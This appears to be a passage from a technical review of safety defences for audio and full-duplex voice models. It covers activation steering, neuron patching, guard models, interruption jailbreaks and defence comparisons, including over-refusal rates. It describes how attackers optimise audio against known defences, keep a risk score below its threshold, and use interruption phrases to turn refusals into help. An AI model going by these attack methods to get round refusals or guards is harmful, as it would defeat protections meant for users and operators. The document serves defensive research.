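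In the adaptive test, the attacker knew ALMGuard's signal and optimised a sound against LLaMA-Omni with the signal in place. The signal is the same for every recording, so an attacker who has it can treat it as part of the model. Jin and colleagues report a success rate 11.9% below the original 78.1%, which is about 66% if they mean percentage points and 69% if they mean a relative fall. The attacker who didn't know the signal had succeeded 2.9% of the time. ALMGuard still did better than the other five defences tested, each of which failed to stop more than 70% of adaptive attacks.

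## Changing internal activations to restore refusal

Developers can also alter the model's activations while it processes a request, without changing the recording or the model's original weights. Steering adds a vector to these activations to push the model towards refusal. Patching replaces or silences the neurons that an attack has disturbed most. Both have sharply reduced harmful answers in some models, but mostly against attackers who didn't expect them.

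Steering changes an activation h to

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where v points towards refusal and α sets the strength. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the model refuses when the first is above 3. A harmful recording produces (4, 4), so the model refuses. An attacker's disturbance changes this to (1, 5), and the model answers. Adding the vector (3, 0) gives (4, 5) and restores the refusal. Patching starts from the size of the changes. The disturbance moved the first number by 3 and the second by 1, so the defence puts the first back to 4. Setting it to 0 instead would remove the attacker's influence on that number, but the model would still answer.

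Steering can also make the model refuse harmless requests. If a harmless question produces (1, 2), adding the same vector gives (4, 2), and the model refuses. Yang and colleagues steered in the opposite direction in a preliminary attempt to reduce the over-refusal they had measured with AOR-Bench.

According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), a direction that controls refusal should cause refusals when added and suppress them when removed, as Arditi and colleagues found in text models. A defence needs to cause refusals, but most of the evidence from audio-language models is about suppressing them.

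### Replacing the neurons an attack disturbs

Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, used patching against optimised waveforms. They computed a disturbance for each of 246 harmful questions in three synthetic voices. The attack succeeded 79.5% of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 91.7% on LLaMA-Omni. To find the neurons responsible, they compared each neuron's activation A on the clean recording x and on the disturbed one, averaged over the L positions in the input:

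$$\Delta A_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\left|A_i(x_n+\delta_n) - A_i(x_n)\right|$$

They then selected the neurons with the largest changes, between 0.1% and 20% of the total, in either the audio encoder or the backbone. They tried three repairs on these neurons: restoring the value from the clean recording, adding 1, and setting the value to 0.

Without a defence, Qwen2-Audio gave safe answers to 20.5% of the attacked recordings. The best repairs raised this to up to 99%, and restoring clean values worked better than the other two methods. The table shows how several defences affected ordinary use, with chat scored from 1 to 10.

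| Defence on Qwen2-Audio | Word error rate, clear speech (%) | Word error rate, harder speech (%) | Chat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 5.3 | 6.77 |
| Random noise, lowest level | 7.3 | 21.3 | 5.96 |
| Noise-reduction program | 3.4 | 6.8 | 6.28 |
| Restore 10% of encoder neurons | 2.9 | 6.3 | 6.41 |
| Restore 5% of backbone neurons | 3.2 | 5.9 | 6.80 |
| Add 1 to 0.1% of encoder neurons | 85.9 | 90.7 | 5.97 |

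Patching the backbone did almost no harm in these tests. Adding 1 to the activation of one in every thousand encoder neurons made the model nearly useless for transcription, so the encoder seems much easier to disrupt.

However, the safety and usefulness results come from different set-ups. In the safety tests, Djanibekov and colleagues took the replacement values from the original clean recording, which a deployed assistant wouldn't have. In the usefulness tests, they took the values from a version cleaned by a noise-reduction program, as a deployed assistant would have to. Noise reduction alone raised the share of safe answers to 99.2%, so patching with the program's output might work nearly as well, but they didn't test that combination for safety.

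The researchers detected harmful answers by matching phrases, so a meaningless reply could count as safe. Their implementation also requires three times as much inference. Patching is meant to recover what the model would have computed from the clean recording, so it shouldn't help when that recording already gets a harmful answer, as may happen with a reworded request.

### A refusal vector taken from text

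Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, steer the model with a vector that comes from a typed sentence. They took 100 spoken harmful questions, each accompanied by a typed instruction to give detailed steps. They ran the model on every question twice, the second time with "I cannot assist with that." added to the instruction. At each layer, the vector is the difference between the average activations:

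$$v = \mu_{\text{harmful speech + refusal sentence}} - \mu_{\text{harmful speech}}$$

The recordings are the same in both runs, so the difference comes from the added sentence.

A further step is meant to protect harmless requests. Lin and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart to each question, for example by asking how to obtain an official bank statement instead of a fake one. They used principal component analysis to find the ten directions in which the activations for these harmless questions varied most. With those directions as the columns of a matrix U, they removed them from the vector:

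$$v_\perp = (I - UU^{\top})\,v$$

If harmless requests in the two-number example differ mainly in the second number, a vector of (3, 2) becomes (3, 0). While the model writes its answer, the method adds a tenth of this new vector at every layer for every token.

The table gives results on spoken questions from the same source as those used to build the vector. The balanced score averages the share of harmful requests the model refuses and the share of harmless requests it doesn't refuse.

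| Model | Harmful answers, before (%) | Harmful answers, after (%) | Balanced score, before (%) | Balanced score, after (%) | Over-refusal, before (%) | Over-refusal, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6 | 10.8 | 70.2 | 80.0 | 21.6 | not given |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6 | 10.0 | 61.4 | 88.8 | not given | not given |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0 | 31.2 | 71.8 | 80.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2 | 5.2 | 95.3 | 94.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
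| Voxtral-Mini | 34.0 | 30.0 | 71.4 | 69.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Steering reduced harmful answers by 2 to 11 percentage points in the three models at the bottom of the table, much less than in Qwen2-Audio. It caused few wrongful refusals in those three models. The safety prompt AdaShield lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's harmful answers more than steering did, to 25.2%, but made the model refuse 54.4% of the harmless questions.

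The balanced score doesn't show how much Qwen2-Audio over-refuses. A score of 80% means that the refusal rate is about 60 points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The model could be refusing 60% of harmful requests and no harmless ones, or all harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones. When *AEGIS* retested the method on this model, over-refusal on XSTest rose by 41.6 points.

The automatic judge probably overstated the harm slightly. Human annotators labelled 500 answers and disagreed with it on 46. In 43 of those cases, the judge had marked a safe answer as unsafe, typically a refusal followed by an explanation of why the request was dangerous.

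SARSteer adds the same vector to every request, harmful or not. Removing the ten directions prevents wrongful refusals only if those refusals depend on them. Lin and colleagues report that harmful requests' activations align somewhat better with the vector than harmless ones do, and they present this as evidence that the method is selective. The evidence is only indirect, because that alignment doesn't determine how much the method adds.

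### Steering only when a request leans towards refusal

A method called MARS checks each input before steering the model's activations. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) tested it in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* on models that accept images and video, but not on audio. They computed a refusal direction from typed requests only, subtracting the average activation on harmless requests that were answered from the average on harmful requests that were refused. Steering with this direction made models refuse safe images as well, because image activations lay towards refusal whatever the image showed.

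To correct this, the researchers ran the model on 128 randomly coloured images with no recognisable content and subtracted the average activation from that of each new input:

$$h_c = h - \mu_{\text{neutral}}, \qquad s = \max(0,\ h_c\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$$

Here d̂ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. If the centred activation points away from refusal, s is zero and the method changes nothing. Otherwise, the activation moves towards refusal by a distance r, which is its distance to the nearer of the two averages from text:

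$$h' = h + r\,\frac{s}{\lVert s\rVert}, \qquad r = \min\big(\lVert h_c-\mu_{\text{answered}}\rVert,\ \lVert h_c-\mu_{\text{refused}}\rVert\big)$$

Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0), the neutral average is (2, 1), and the centred text averages are (6, 2) for refused requests and (−4, 2) for answered ones. An input at (5, 3) becomes (3, 2) after centring, which leans towards refusal. The nearer text average, (6, 2), is 3 away, so the method moves the input's original activation 3 units along the refusal direction, to (8, 3). An input at (1, 3) becomes (−1, 2), which leans away from refusal, so the method leaves it unchanged.

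MARS steers at one layer, chosen mainly with typed examples. During the answer, it steers only the first token. It raised Qwen3-VL's refusals of unsafe images from 14.2% to 78.5% and of safe ones from 0.1% to 2.2%. For InternVL 3.5, refusals rose from 11.2% to 70.4% on unsafe images and from 0.5% to 10.3% on safe ones. Video results varied more. Refusals of harmful requests about videos rose from 28.8% to 88.2% for Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% for InternVL 3.5. Four of the five models kept their scores on a general test of image understanding, while Qwen3.5's fell from 50.8% to 38.2%.

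Centring did more to prevent refusals of safe images than the check for a lean towards refusal. Without centring, the model Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images, compared with 7.3% with the complete method. Removing the check hardly changed refusal rates but lowered scores on a harder general test by 0.5 to 2.2 points.

A version for audio would need neutral recordings in place of the coloured images. Silence and random noise are candidates, but the choice may matter because either can change how a model responds to typed harmful questions, as happened with Qwen-Audio. The method also needs a backbone that refuses at least some harmful text, because otherwise there is no refusal direction to extract.

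### Can a refusal vector come from audio?

Lin and colleagues computed vectors from text because the two they had computed from speech made their models less safe. One was the average activation on harmless spoken questions minus the average on harmful ones. The other was the average on harmful questions that the model refused minus the average on those it answered. The table gives the share of harmful answers after adding each vector.

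| Model | No steering (%) | Harmless minus harmful (%) | Refused minus answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6 | 84.0 | 90.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6 | 72.4 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0 | 58.8 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2 | 62.8 | 15.2 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 34.0 | 50.8 | 26.8 |

They conclude that speech activations can't serve as a basis for safety steering. But Foo and Lee added a vector computed from audio at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni, and the first-token refusal margin on harmless requests rose by 7.24, whereas random directions lowered it by 0.24.

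Differences in the vectors' signs explain much of this conflict. Foo and Lee subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one, as Arditi and colleagues had done for text. The harmless-minus-harmful vector points the opposite way, so adding it should weaken refusal, and harmful answers did rise in all five models. The three newer models also refused none of the harmless questions with this vector, which is consistent with a general loss of refusal. Lin and colleagues chose the sign to move harmful requests towards the region of safe ones, but models usually answer safe requests.

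The refused-minus-answered vector does point towards refusal, so its failure is harder to explain. It made four of the five models less safe and improved only Voxtral-Mini. The vector may capture differences in subject, since a model may refuse questions about weapons and answer those about fraud. For Qwen3-Omni, the vector may also have been built from very few answered questions. The model refused about 92% of the harmful test questions. If it refused the same share of the 100 questions used to build the vector, only about eight were in the answered group.

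The methods also differed in where and how strongly they steered. Foo and Lee added the full difference at one layer, which they had already found to matter for refusal, while Lin and colleagues added a tenth of the difference at every layer. In the MARS experiments, steering every layer instead of the selected one cut Gemma 3's refusals of unsafe images from 43.3% to 0.8%, below the 18.2% it refused without steering. A direction that works at one layer can therefore fail when a method applies a version of it at every layer. But SARSteer's vector works when applied at every layer of Qwen2-Audio, so steering every layer can't be the whole explanation.

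The two studies also measured different things. Foo and Lee's figure of 7.24 is for the first token of answers to harmless requests, and they don't report whether the model then refused. The Qwen2.5-Omni model they tested already refused every harmful request, so their test couldn't show that steering restores lost refusals. Lin and colleagues judged complete answers to harmful questions that came with an instruction to give detailed steps.

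Lin and colleagues blame how the model represents speech. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical structure, Qwen2-Audio's activations for harmful and harmless requests scored 0.67 for text and 0.06 for speech. They argue that the low similarity for speech leaves no usable path from one group to the other. But separation alone doesn't make steering impossible, since Foo and Lee's vector still moved the margin in Qwen2.5-Omni, where harmful and harmless speech were also easy to separate.

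Limited evidence suggests that Qwen2-Audio's activations for speech vary along a refusal direction. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026), the activations' average position along this direction at layer 14 was +0.42 for a neutral voice, −0.18 for fast speech and −0.31 for a panicked voice. The paper describes this result as exploratory. The correlation also doesn't show that moving the activations back would restore refusals. A direct test would be to add the harmful-minus-harmless vector at a single middle layer of both Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, then judge their full answers to harmful and harmless requests.

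### A risk score that switches on safety layers

*AEGIS* first examines whether a model that complies with a spoken jailbreak has failed to detect the risk. At each layer of the backbone, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the activation at the last input token to distinguish harmful recordings that had received unsafe answers from harmless recordings that had received safe ones. They also converted each layer's activations into word probabilities and added up the probabilities of words that begin a refusal.

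In Qwen2-Audio, the classifiers became more accurate in the middle and late layers, while the probability of a refusal word stayed near zero through the final layer. The other five models showed a similar pattern. The refusal probability was low partly because every harmful recording in the test had already received an unsafe answer. The classifiers may also have learned differences other than risk, since the jailbreaks included several languages and conversations between speakers, while the harmless training recordings were synthetic readings of ordinary requests. The probing result therefore doesn't prove that the model represents these requests as dangerous, although a defence only needs the activations to separate them reliably from harmless ones.

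AEGIS reads this signal with a small neural network f attached to one middle layer, which converts the activation there to a risk score g between 0 and 1. The score controls LoRA adapters in later layers:

$$g = \sigma\big(f(h_{\text{middle}})\big), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, g\, B(Ah)$$

A and B are the adapter's two small matrices, and σ keeps the score between 0 and 1. Suppose the adapter's output BAh is (4, 0) and α is 1. A score of 0.95 would add (3.8, 0) to the activation, and a score of 0.05 would add (0.2, 0). In practice, the adapters stay off unless the score passes a threshold. Once they are on, AEGIS raises α in steps until the model meets a set refusal criterion.

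Unlike a fixed steering vector, the adapter's output depends on the activation it receives, and training determines what it does. The original model stays frozen while the score network and adapters learn together by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \text{BCE}(g, z) + 0.01\,g$$

The first term rewards the desired reply. The second is low when the score matches the label z, which is 1 for harmful recordings and 0 for harmless ones. The third discourages unnecessarily high scores.

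The researchers tested six models on three sets of jailbreaks, taken from AJailBench, JALMBench and a benchmark of conversations between speakers. Unsafe answers fell from an average of 17.9% to 0.4% when training included examples from the set being tested, and to 2.6% when it excluded that set. The table shows the rate of unsafe answers for four of the models, averaged over the three sets.

| Model | Unsafe, no defence (%) | Unsafe, attack set in training (%) | Unsafe, attack set left out (%) | Over-refusal, no defence (%) | Over-refusal, attack set in training (%) | Over-refusal, attack set left out (%) |
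|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 23.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 36.8 | 46.1 | 42.1 |
| Voxtral-Small | 22.7 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 10.9 | 12.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14.0 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 10.8 | 21.2 | 20.9 |
| Ultravox v0.5 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 26.8 | 34.3 | 28.1 |

Protection against unfamiliar attacks was weakest in Voxtral-Small, which still gave unsafe answers to 13.2% of the JALMBench jailbreaks when they were excluded from training. The reworded and multilingual requests in that set may have less in common with the other two sets.

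Over-refusal on a spoken version of XSTest rose by an average of 6.3 points across the six models, or 6.9 with the attack set left out. Gemma's rate nearly doubled and Voxtral-Small's more than tripled, though the paper calls the overall increase marginal.

The risk score prevents most of the added refusals of harmless requests. With the adapters in Qwen2-Audio's later layers always on, the rates of unsafe answers on the three left-out sets were 0.3%, 2.0% and 2.2%, compared with 0.8%, 0.8% and 0% for the complete method, but over-refusal rose by 21.9 points instead of 5.3. Ordinary fine-tuning of every layer raised over-refusal only slightly more, so confining the change to the later layers did little to protect harmless requests.

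*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) reports that models that accept several kinds of input share one refusal direction across input types, but that the refusal vector shrinks in their middle layers. The paper introduces OmniSteer, which extracts the shared direction with singular value decomposition, a way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, and uses small adapters to set the steering strength for each request. OmniSteer raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 69.9% to 91.2% while preserving general abilities.

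### Access to the model and attackers who know the defence

These methods read and change activations, so using them requires the model's weights and control over the software that runs the model. A company that rents a closed voice model can't add them, though the model's maker can. The operator of a service built on an open model can use these defences to protect that service, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without them.

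Most of the published attacks were not designed to get around the defence. Djanibekov and colleagues used recordings optimised against the unprotected model. The AEGIS researchers state that they tested no adaptive attacks. D'Incà and colleagues used existing jailbreak benchmarks, whose attacks were not adapted to the steering.

Lin and colleagues describe two of their tests as adaptive. In one, another model repeatedly reworded each request before a synthetic voice read it aloud. Kimi-Audio gave harmful answers 58% of the time without steering and 10% with it. In the other, a synthetic voice read out an optimised text suffix, and steering reduced the rate from 14% to 6%. Each test used 50 questions. Lin and colleagues explain how they adapted these attacks to audio, but not whether they optimised them against the steered model.

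They also optimised the waveform directly against Qwen2-Audio. Without steering, 24.4% of the altered recordings got harmful answers, compared with 51.6% of unaltered recordings and 27.2% for random noise. Because the attack worked no better than noise, the fall to 6.0% with SARSteer is little evidence of how well it would defend against a competent attacker.

A white-box attacker can plan for a fixed steering vector, as for ALMGuard's fixed signal. In the two-number example, the attacker would aim for a first number below 0 instead of below 3, so adding 3 would no longer restore the refusal. This may require a louder disturbance. To beat AEGIS, the attacker would have to keep the risk score below the threshold while still getting a harmful answer. This is harder, but the score comes from a small neural network, so the attacker can calculate gradients through it as through the rest of the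 model.

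## Guard models and decisions made while the user is still speaking

A guard model runs separately from the assistant, so an operator can add one even to a rented voice model whose weights it cannot access. The guard classifies the user's recording, the assistant's answer or both, and the service blocks whatever the guard flags. Several recent guards process audio directly and do well on complete recordings. In a live conversation, however, the guard may have received only part of the request when the assistant starts to answer.

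### Guards that take sound as input

Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, built a small guard on Whisper's encoder, which they left unchanged. The guard averages the encoder's vectors e over the T time steps of the recording:

$$h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t$$

A small network then turns the average into a probability that the request is malicious. Only this network, with about 130,000 parameters, needs training. A decision takes 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics card, because the guard doesn't wait for a transcript.

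Voice actors recorded 6,310 English clips in a studio for the project, 2,000 of them malicious. Typical malicious clips try to override the assistant's instructions or obtain a password, unlike the requests for dangerous information in most jailbreak benchmarks. On clips outside the training data, the guard missed 7 of 300 malicious clips and wrongly flagged 1 of 647 harmless ones.

These results probably overstate the guard's accuracy. Emvo, which makes the guard, ran the test, and the harmless examples in the paper are requests such as setting a timer, which are easy to tell from an attempt to steal a password. Four of the seven missed clips had significant background noise, and two lasted less than two seconds. The one clip that caused a false alarm had a non-native accent and overlapping voices. Averaging the vectors may also hide a brief harmful phrase. The guard pads or trims every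 recording to 30 seconds, which gives 1,500 vectors, so a phrase lasting 0.8 seconds supplies only about 40 of them.

SALMONN-Guard is much larger, and it also takes any typed text that accompanies the recording. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on about 10,400 examples, 82% of them harmful. The attacks hide harmful speech under harmless speech, play harmful sounds behind it, or pair a harmful dialogue with an innocent-looking typed question about it. They succeeded 11.3% of the time against SALMONN-Guard and 66.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The paper's abstract gives 20% for the guard, but 11.3% is the weighted average of its three detailed results.)

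In the first two kinds of attack, an attack succeeds when the model judges a harmful recording acceptable, for example to play to a child, so Gemini's 66.8% is not a rate of harmful answers. SALMONN-Guard raised no false alarms on 400 harmless recordings, but Yang and colleagues designed that set to match the first two kinds of attack, so the result doesn't show how often the guard would block a harmless dialogue about a sensitive subject. In tests on two kinds of attack absent from its training, the guard missed none of 246 attacks of one kind and 3% of the other. The main results cover accuracy, not speed, but the guard has 7 billion parameters and needs far more computation per decision than VoiceSHIELD.

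The guard system in *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) has two parts. One estimates from the waveform whether the recording contains, for example, gunfire, a child's voice or a public figure's voice. The other transcribes the speech with Whisper and classifies the text, so the system still depends partly on a transcript. To prepare the text classifier for recognition errors, the team converted some of its training text to speech and back.

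Rules then combine the two sets of scores. For example, a rule might block a recording only if it scores at least 0.5 for both a public figure's voice and misinformation. An operator can change the rules without retraining either part.

AudioGuard's average accuracy was 87.1%, compared with 74.0% for Gemini 3, the best of the five general models tested as guards. A prediction usually counted as correct only if it named both the right sound risk and the right content risk, which favours a system trained on the same categories. AudioGuard scored 83.2% on the speech part of the team's own benchmark, compared with 35.7% for Gemini, but led its closest rival by only 1.3 to 6.3 points on four outside benchmarks. AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per recording and Gemini took 3.2, but Gemini's time includes sending the recording to Google and getting an answer back.

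### How a full-duplex model can answer too early

The tests of all three guards use complete recordings, but a full-duplex model may start to reply before the user finishes speaking. Moshi, an early full-duplex model, splits time into 80-millisecond frames. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) explains that at each step the model receives the latest frame of the user's speech as eight tokens and produces a frame of its own speech and a text token. While it listens, it produces silence and a filler token. It can start speaking at any point in the user's sentence by predicting speech instead of silence for the next frame. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that Moshi's response delay is about 200 milliseconds in practice.

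Suppose a user asks, "Could you explain how I can get into my neighbour's email account?" At 2.5 words per second, these twelve words take 4.8 seconds, or 60 frames. After two seconds, the model and any guard have received five words, "Could you explain how I". The tenth word, "neighbour's", makes the request harmful, and it ends at 4.0 seconds. If the user had said "my own" instead of "my neighbour's", the first nine words would have been the same.

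A guard that decides after two seconds must therefore treat both requests alike, unless the voice or the earlier conversation helps tell them apart. If one in 100 requests with that opening is harmful, blocking them all would stop 99 harmless requests for each harmful one. Better training can't solve this, because the user hasn't yet said the part that shows whether the request is harmful.

Models vary widely in how often they start speaking too early. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on recordings of people talking without a substantial pause. Moshi stayed silent, apart from brief acknowledgements, in 75.0% of cases and GPT-Realtime-2.1 in 99.5%. The other three commercial models ranged from 86.0% to 98.5%. The recordings were of ordinary conversations, so the results don't show whether models that speak early say anything harmful.

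### Four ways to handle an unfinished request

A service can wait for the whole request, let the model start answering and interrupt it if necessary, check the request repeatedly as it grows, or hold back the answer until a classifier has checked it. The table compares these options for the email example. Its figures are illustrative calculations, not measurements, and assume a guard with VoiceSHIELD's speed and false-alarm rate, a model that can start speaking 0.2 seconds after the request ends, and a half-second pause to confirm that the user has finished.

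| Option | Added delay | False alarms | Harmful speech heard before a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the whole request | 0.6 seconds | 0.15% of requests | None |
| Start, then stop if the guard objects | None | 0.15% of requests, each cut off mid-answer | About 1 word |
| Check every second | None | Up to 0.75% for five checks | Up to about 2 words |
| Hold back 2 seconds of the answer | 2.1 seconds | About 2% for a 30-second answer in 15 pieces | About 3 words, if the classifier needs 8 to recognise harm |

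Waiting until the user finishes gives the guard the most information, but people pause in mid-sentence. If the user hesitates for half a second after "how I can get into", the service may treat the fragment as complete. Waiting longer reduces this risk but slows every reply.

A service that starts a reply before the guard finishes, and stops it if necessary, needs a fast guard. If the guard took 1.4 seconds, like AudioGuard, instead of 0.1, like VoiceSHIELD, the user would hear about four words before the block. The service should also cut the audio itself instead of relying on the model to stop speaking. When users interrupted the models in Dong and colleagues' tests, the median time to stop ranged from 0.96 seconds for Moshi to 5.20 seconds for Raon-SpeechChat, long enough for two to thirteen more words.

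With repeated checks, a guard doesn't have to detect when the request ends, but each check is another chance of a false alarm. If the checks were independent and each had a 0.15% false-alarm rate, checking every second for ten minutes of speech would produce at least one false alarm 59% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster in the same conversations, which would lower that figure, but a guard trained on complete requests may make more errors on fragments. Each check also has to cover the whole request so far, because the latest second alone can sound harmless, as in the example, where the last second contains little more than "email account".

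Holding back the answer lets the classifier check it before the user hears it and catch harm that the request didn't reveal. OpenAI has used an output classifier to catch unauthorised voices. The delay depends on how the model produces speech. Moshi writes each word at about the time it speaks it, so checking two seconds of speech in advance delays the answer by about two seconds. Some other models write their text ahead of the audio, so a classifier could check that text while the user is still hearing earlier words.

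Many current products may be able to wait for a guard's verdict with little added delay. The four commercial models in DuplexAct took a median of 2.6 to 3.1 seconds to resume after a user's interruption ended. A guard as fast as VoiceSHIELD, or even AudioGuard, could finish within that time. The trade-off between safety and speed is much harder for a model that replies in a fifth of a second.

### Tests with interruptions

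There is little direct evidence on the safety of full-duplex models, and the main tests cover the models themselves rather than guards placed around them. In *MTR-DuplexBench*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) gave Moshi ten spoken harmful requests in a row. Moshi refused 91.0% of requests when each came after the previous answer and 90.7% when each interrupted it. Freeze-Omni refused 99.7% and 99.5%, respectively.

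Interrupting alone therefore made almost no difference. But Moshi may have refused partly because it was confused, since it successfully answered only 41.9% of harmless questions over ten rounds. The requests were also unrelated to one another, so the test doesn't cover a harmful request split over several turns. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) includes safety tasks in conversations with an automated examiner. It found more generally that full-duplex systems often get confused when both sides talk at once.

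An interruption designed to overcome a refusal can do much more damage. *DuplexJail* (Roh, Chandran and colleagues, 2026) followed each harmful request with a short recorded phrase inviting the model to continue as if it had already agreed, and varied when the phrase arrived. The table gives the attack success rate on 520 requests.

| Model | No phrase (%) | As the request ends (%) | One second later (%) | After the answer ends (%) |
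|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 6.5 | 29.3 | 40.3 | 31.2 |
| PersonaPlex-RL | 9.4 | 39.9 | 48.7 | 37.9 |
| FLM-Audio | 19.3 | 15.1 | 18.6 | 20.2 |
| BayLing-Duplex | 41.2 | 34.2 | 15.3 | 40.3 |

PersonaPlex uses Moshi's architecture, according to *M3-DuplexBench* (2026), and PersonaPlex-RL has had further training to make it converse more naturally. For PersonaPlex, most of the increase doesn't require an interruption. The phrase added 24.7 percentage points as an ordinary follow-up and 33.8 points when it arrived one second after the request. Roh and colleagues had chosen the phrase for its effect on this model and these requests. On 200 other requests, the rate rose from 11.0% to 23.7% with an ordinary follow-up and to 25.7% with a half-second delay, so interrupting gave almost no advantage.

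The effect of an interruption depends heavily on its wording. In a first trial on PersonaPlex, four of the eight phrases listed in the paper lowered the attack success rate. FLM-Audio resisted the phrase in the table, but another phrase, spoken half a second after the request, raised its rate from 19.3% to 29.6%. FLM-Audio usually hadn't begun to answer by then, so that phrase acted more like an extension of the request than an interruption. BayLing-Duplex's lower rates don't necessarily mean it became safer, because interruptions may have cut its answers short.

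These phrases are harmless by themselves, so a guard that checked only the last few seconds of the user's speech would probably let them through. A guard that checked only the start of the answer could miss a refusal that later turned into help. The guard would need to check the original request together with the interruption, and keep checking the answer until it ended.

Sometimes the safe response is to speak before the user has finished. DuplexAct includes cases in which users describe something dangerous they are about to do, such as typing an address into a navigation system while driving, and cases in which users are struggling and need help. GPT-Realtime-2.1 interrupted in 8.8% of these cases, and Grok Voice never did. Moshi interrupted in 67.5%, but none of its interruptions addressed the problem. A service that always waits for the end of the request would prevent such interruptions,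 including the rare useful ones.

### What drops out of a spoken answer

An answer can also be unsafe because of what it omits. *Not the Same Protector* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) tested how four assistants respond to a person in distress. The user describes an argument that turned physical and left them injured, without saying how badly. The team presented this account 30 times to each of the assistants' text apps, voice apps and developer programming interfaces (APIs). Two researchers coded every response. The table shows how many of the 30 answers contained each element, and how that number changed from the text app to the voice app.

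| Assistant | Median length in words | Advice to seek medical care | Question about the user's safety or condition | Blame for the other person | Advice to keep away from that person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 217 → 76 | 30 → 25 | 23 → 22 | 21 → 5 | 3 → 3 |
| Gemini | 404 → 44 | 30 → 25 | 28 → 8 | 29 → 1 | 26 → 1 |
| GPT | 118 → 113 | 30 → 21 | 4 → 15 | 7 → 2 | 23 → 11 |
| Grok | 388 → 42 | 30 → 10 | 0 → 4 | 30 → 5 | 21 → 1 |

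Medical advice became less common in all four voice apps. Every assistant except GPT still expressed sympathy in at least 28 of 30 spoken answers, and GPT did so in 22. Losing some of the other elements may be harmless or even an improvement, since the assistant knows only one side of the argument. The drop in medical advice is more worrying because, as Lee and colleagues point out, UK guidance recommends that anyone with concerns after a head injury seek medical advice immediately.

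Shorter answers explain only part of the change. GPT's spoken answers were about as long as its written ones, yet nine of the 30 spoken answers omitted the advice. Gemini's answers through its API had a median of 45 words, and all 30 included the advice. Answers from its voice app had a median of 44 words, but five omitted it. Within each voice app, however, answers with the advice were longer than those without it. For GPT, the median was 140 words with the advice and 26 without.

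The coding rules also affect the result. "You should see a doctor" counts as medical advice, but "Do you need to see a doctor?" counts as a question about the user's condition. Some spoken answers may therefore have raised the subject with a question and left the advice for the next turn. The study recorded only one turn, so it can't show whether that happened. This explanation fits Claude and GPT better than Grok, whose voice app asked such a question in only four of 30 answers.

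The comparison with the APIs is less reliable than the one between apps. None of the four assistants asked about the user's safety when accessed through an API, but the APIs and apps ran different models, and Claude's API received a transcript with measurements of the voice instead of the recording. The GPT app results came from a work-oriented interface, which may have changed its answers. The study also used only one story in one language, so it shows that an assistant's protective advice can change between text and voice, but not how often this happens in other emergencies.

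## Defences tested side by side

Most results so far come from the people who built each defence, who chose their own models, attacks and judges. Two comparisons from 2026 ran the same tests on several defences. In the first, a guard model and a safety prompt made ten open models safer, but the models also refused many more harmless requests. In the second, three of four published defences did much worse on Qwen2-Audio than in their own papers.

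### A guard and a safety prompt on ten models

Feng and colleagues gave ten open models 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in synthetic speech. They tested each model alone, behind the VoiceSHIELD guard, and with a safety prompt. The prompt told the model to refuse practical help with harmful acts but to answer harmless questions on sensitive subjects normally.

Three of the attacks reworded the request, using standard text-jailbreak language, a role-play, or a longer message that hid the request among harmless tasks. The other two tried 20 versions of each recording and succeeded if any version worked. The acoustic attack varied the speaker's language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speaking rate, while the signal attack varied properties such as pitch, noise and echo. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the ten models. The times, measured with no defence in place, cover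 preparing the audio, getting answers and judging them.

| Attack | No defence (%) | VoiceSHIELD (%) | Safety prompt (%) | Time per request (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Standard jailbreak language | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 10.7 |
| Role-play | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 | 11.9 |
| Request among harmless tasks | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 | 11.2 |
| 20 acoustic versions | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 | 74.8 |
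| 20 signal versions | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 | 58.5 |
| Average of the six rows | 24.5 | 16.5 | 6.4 | |
| Over-refusal | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 | |

The averages include requests without any attack. For the five attacks alone, they are 28.0% with no defence, 19.0% with the guard and 7.7% with the prompt.

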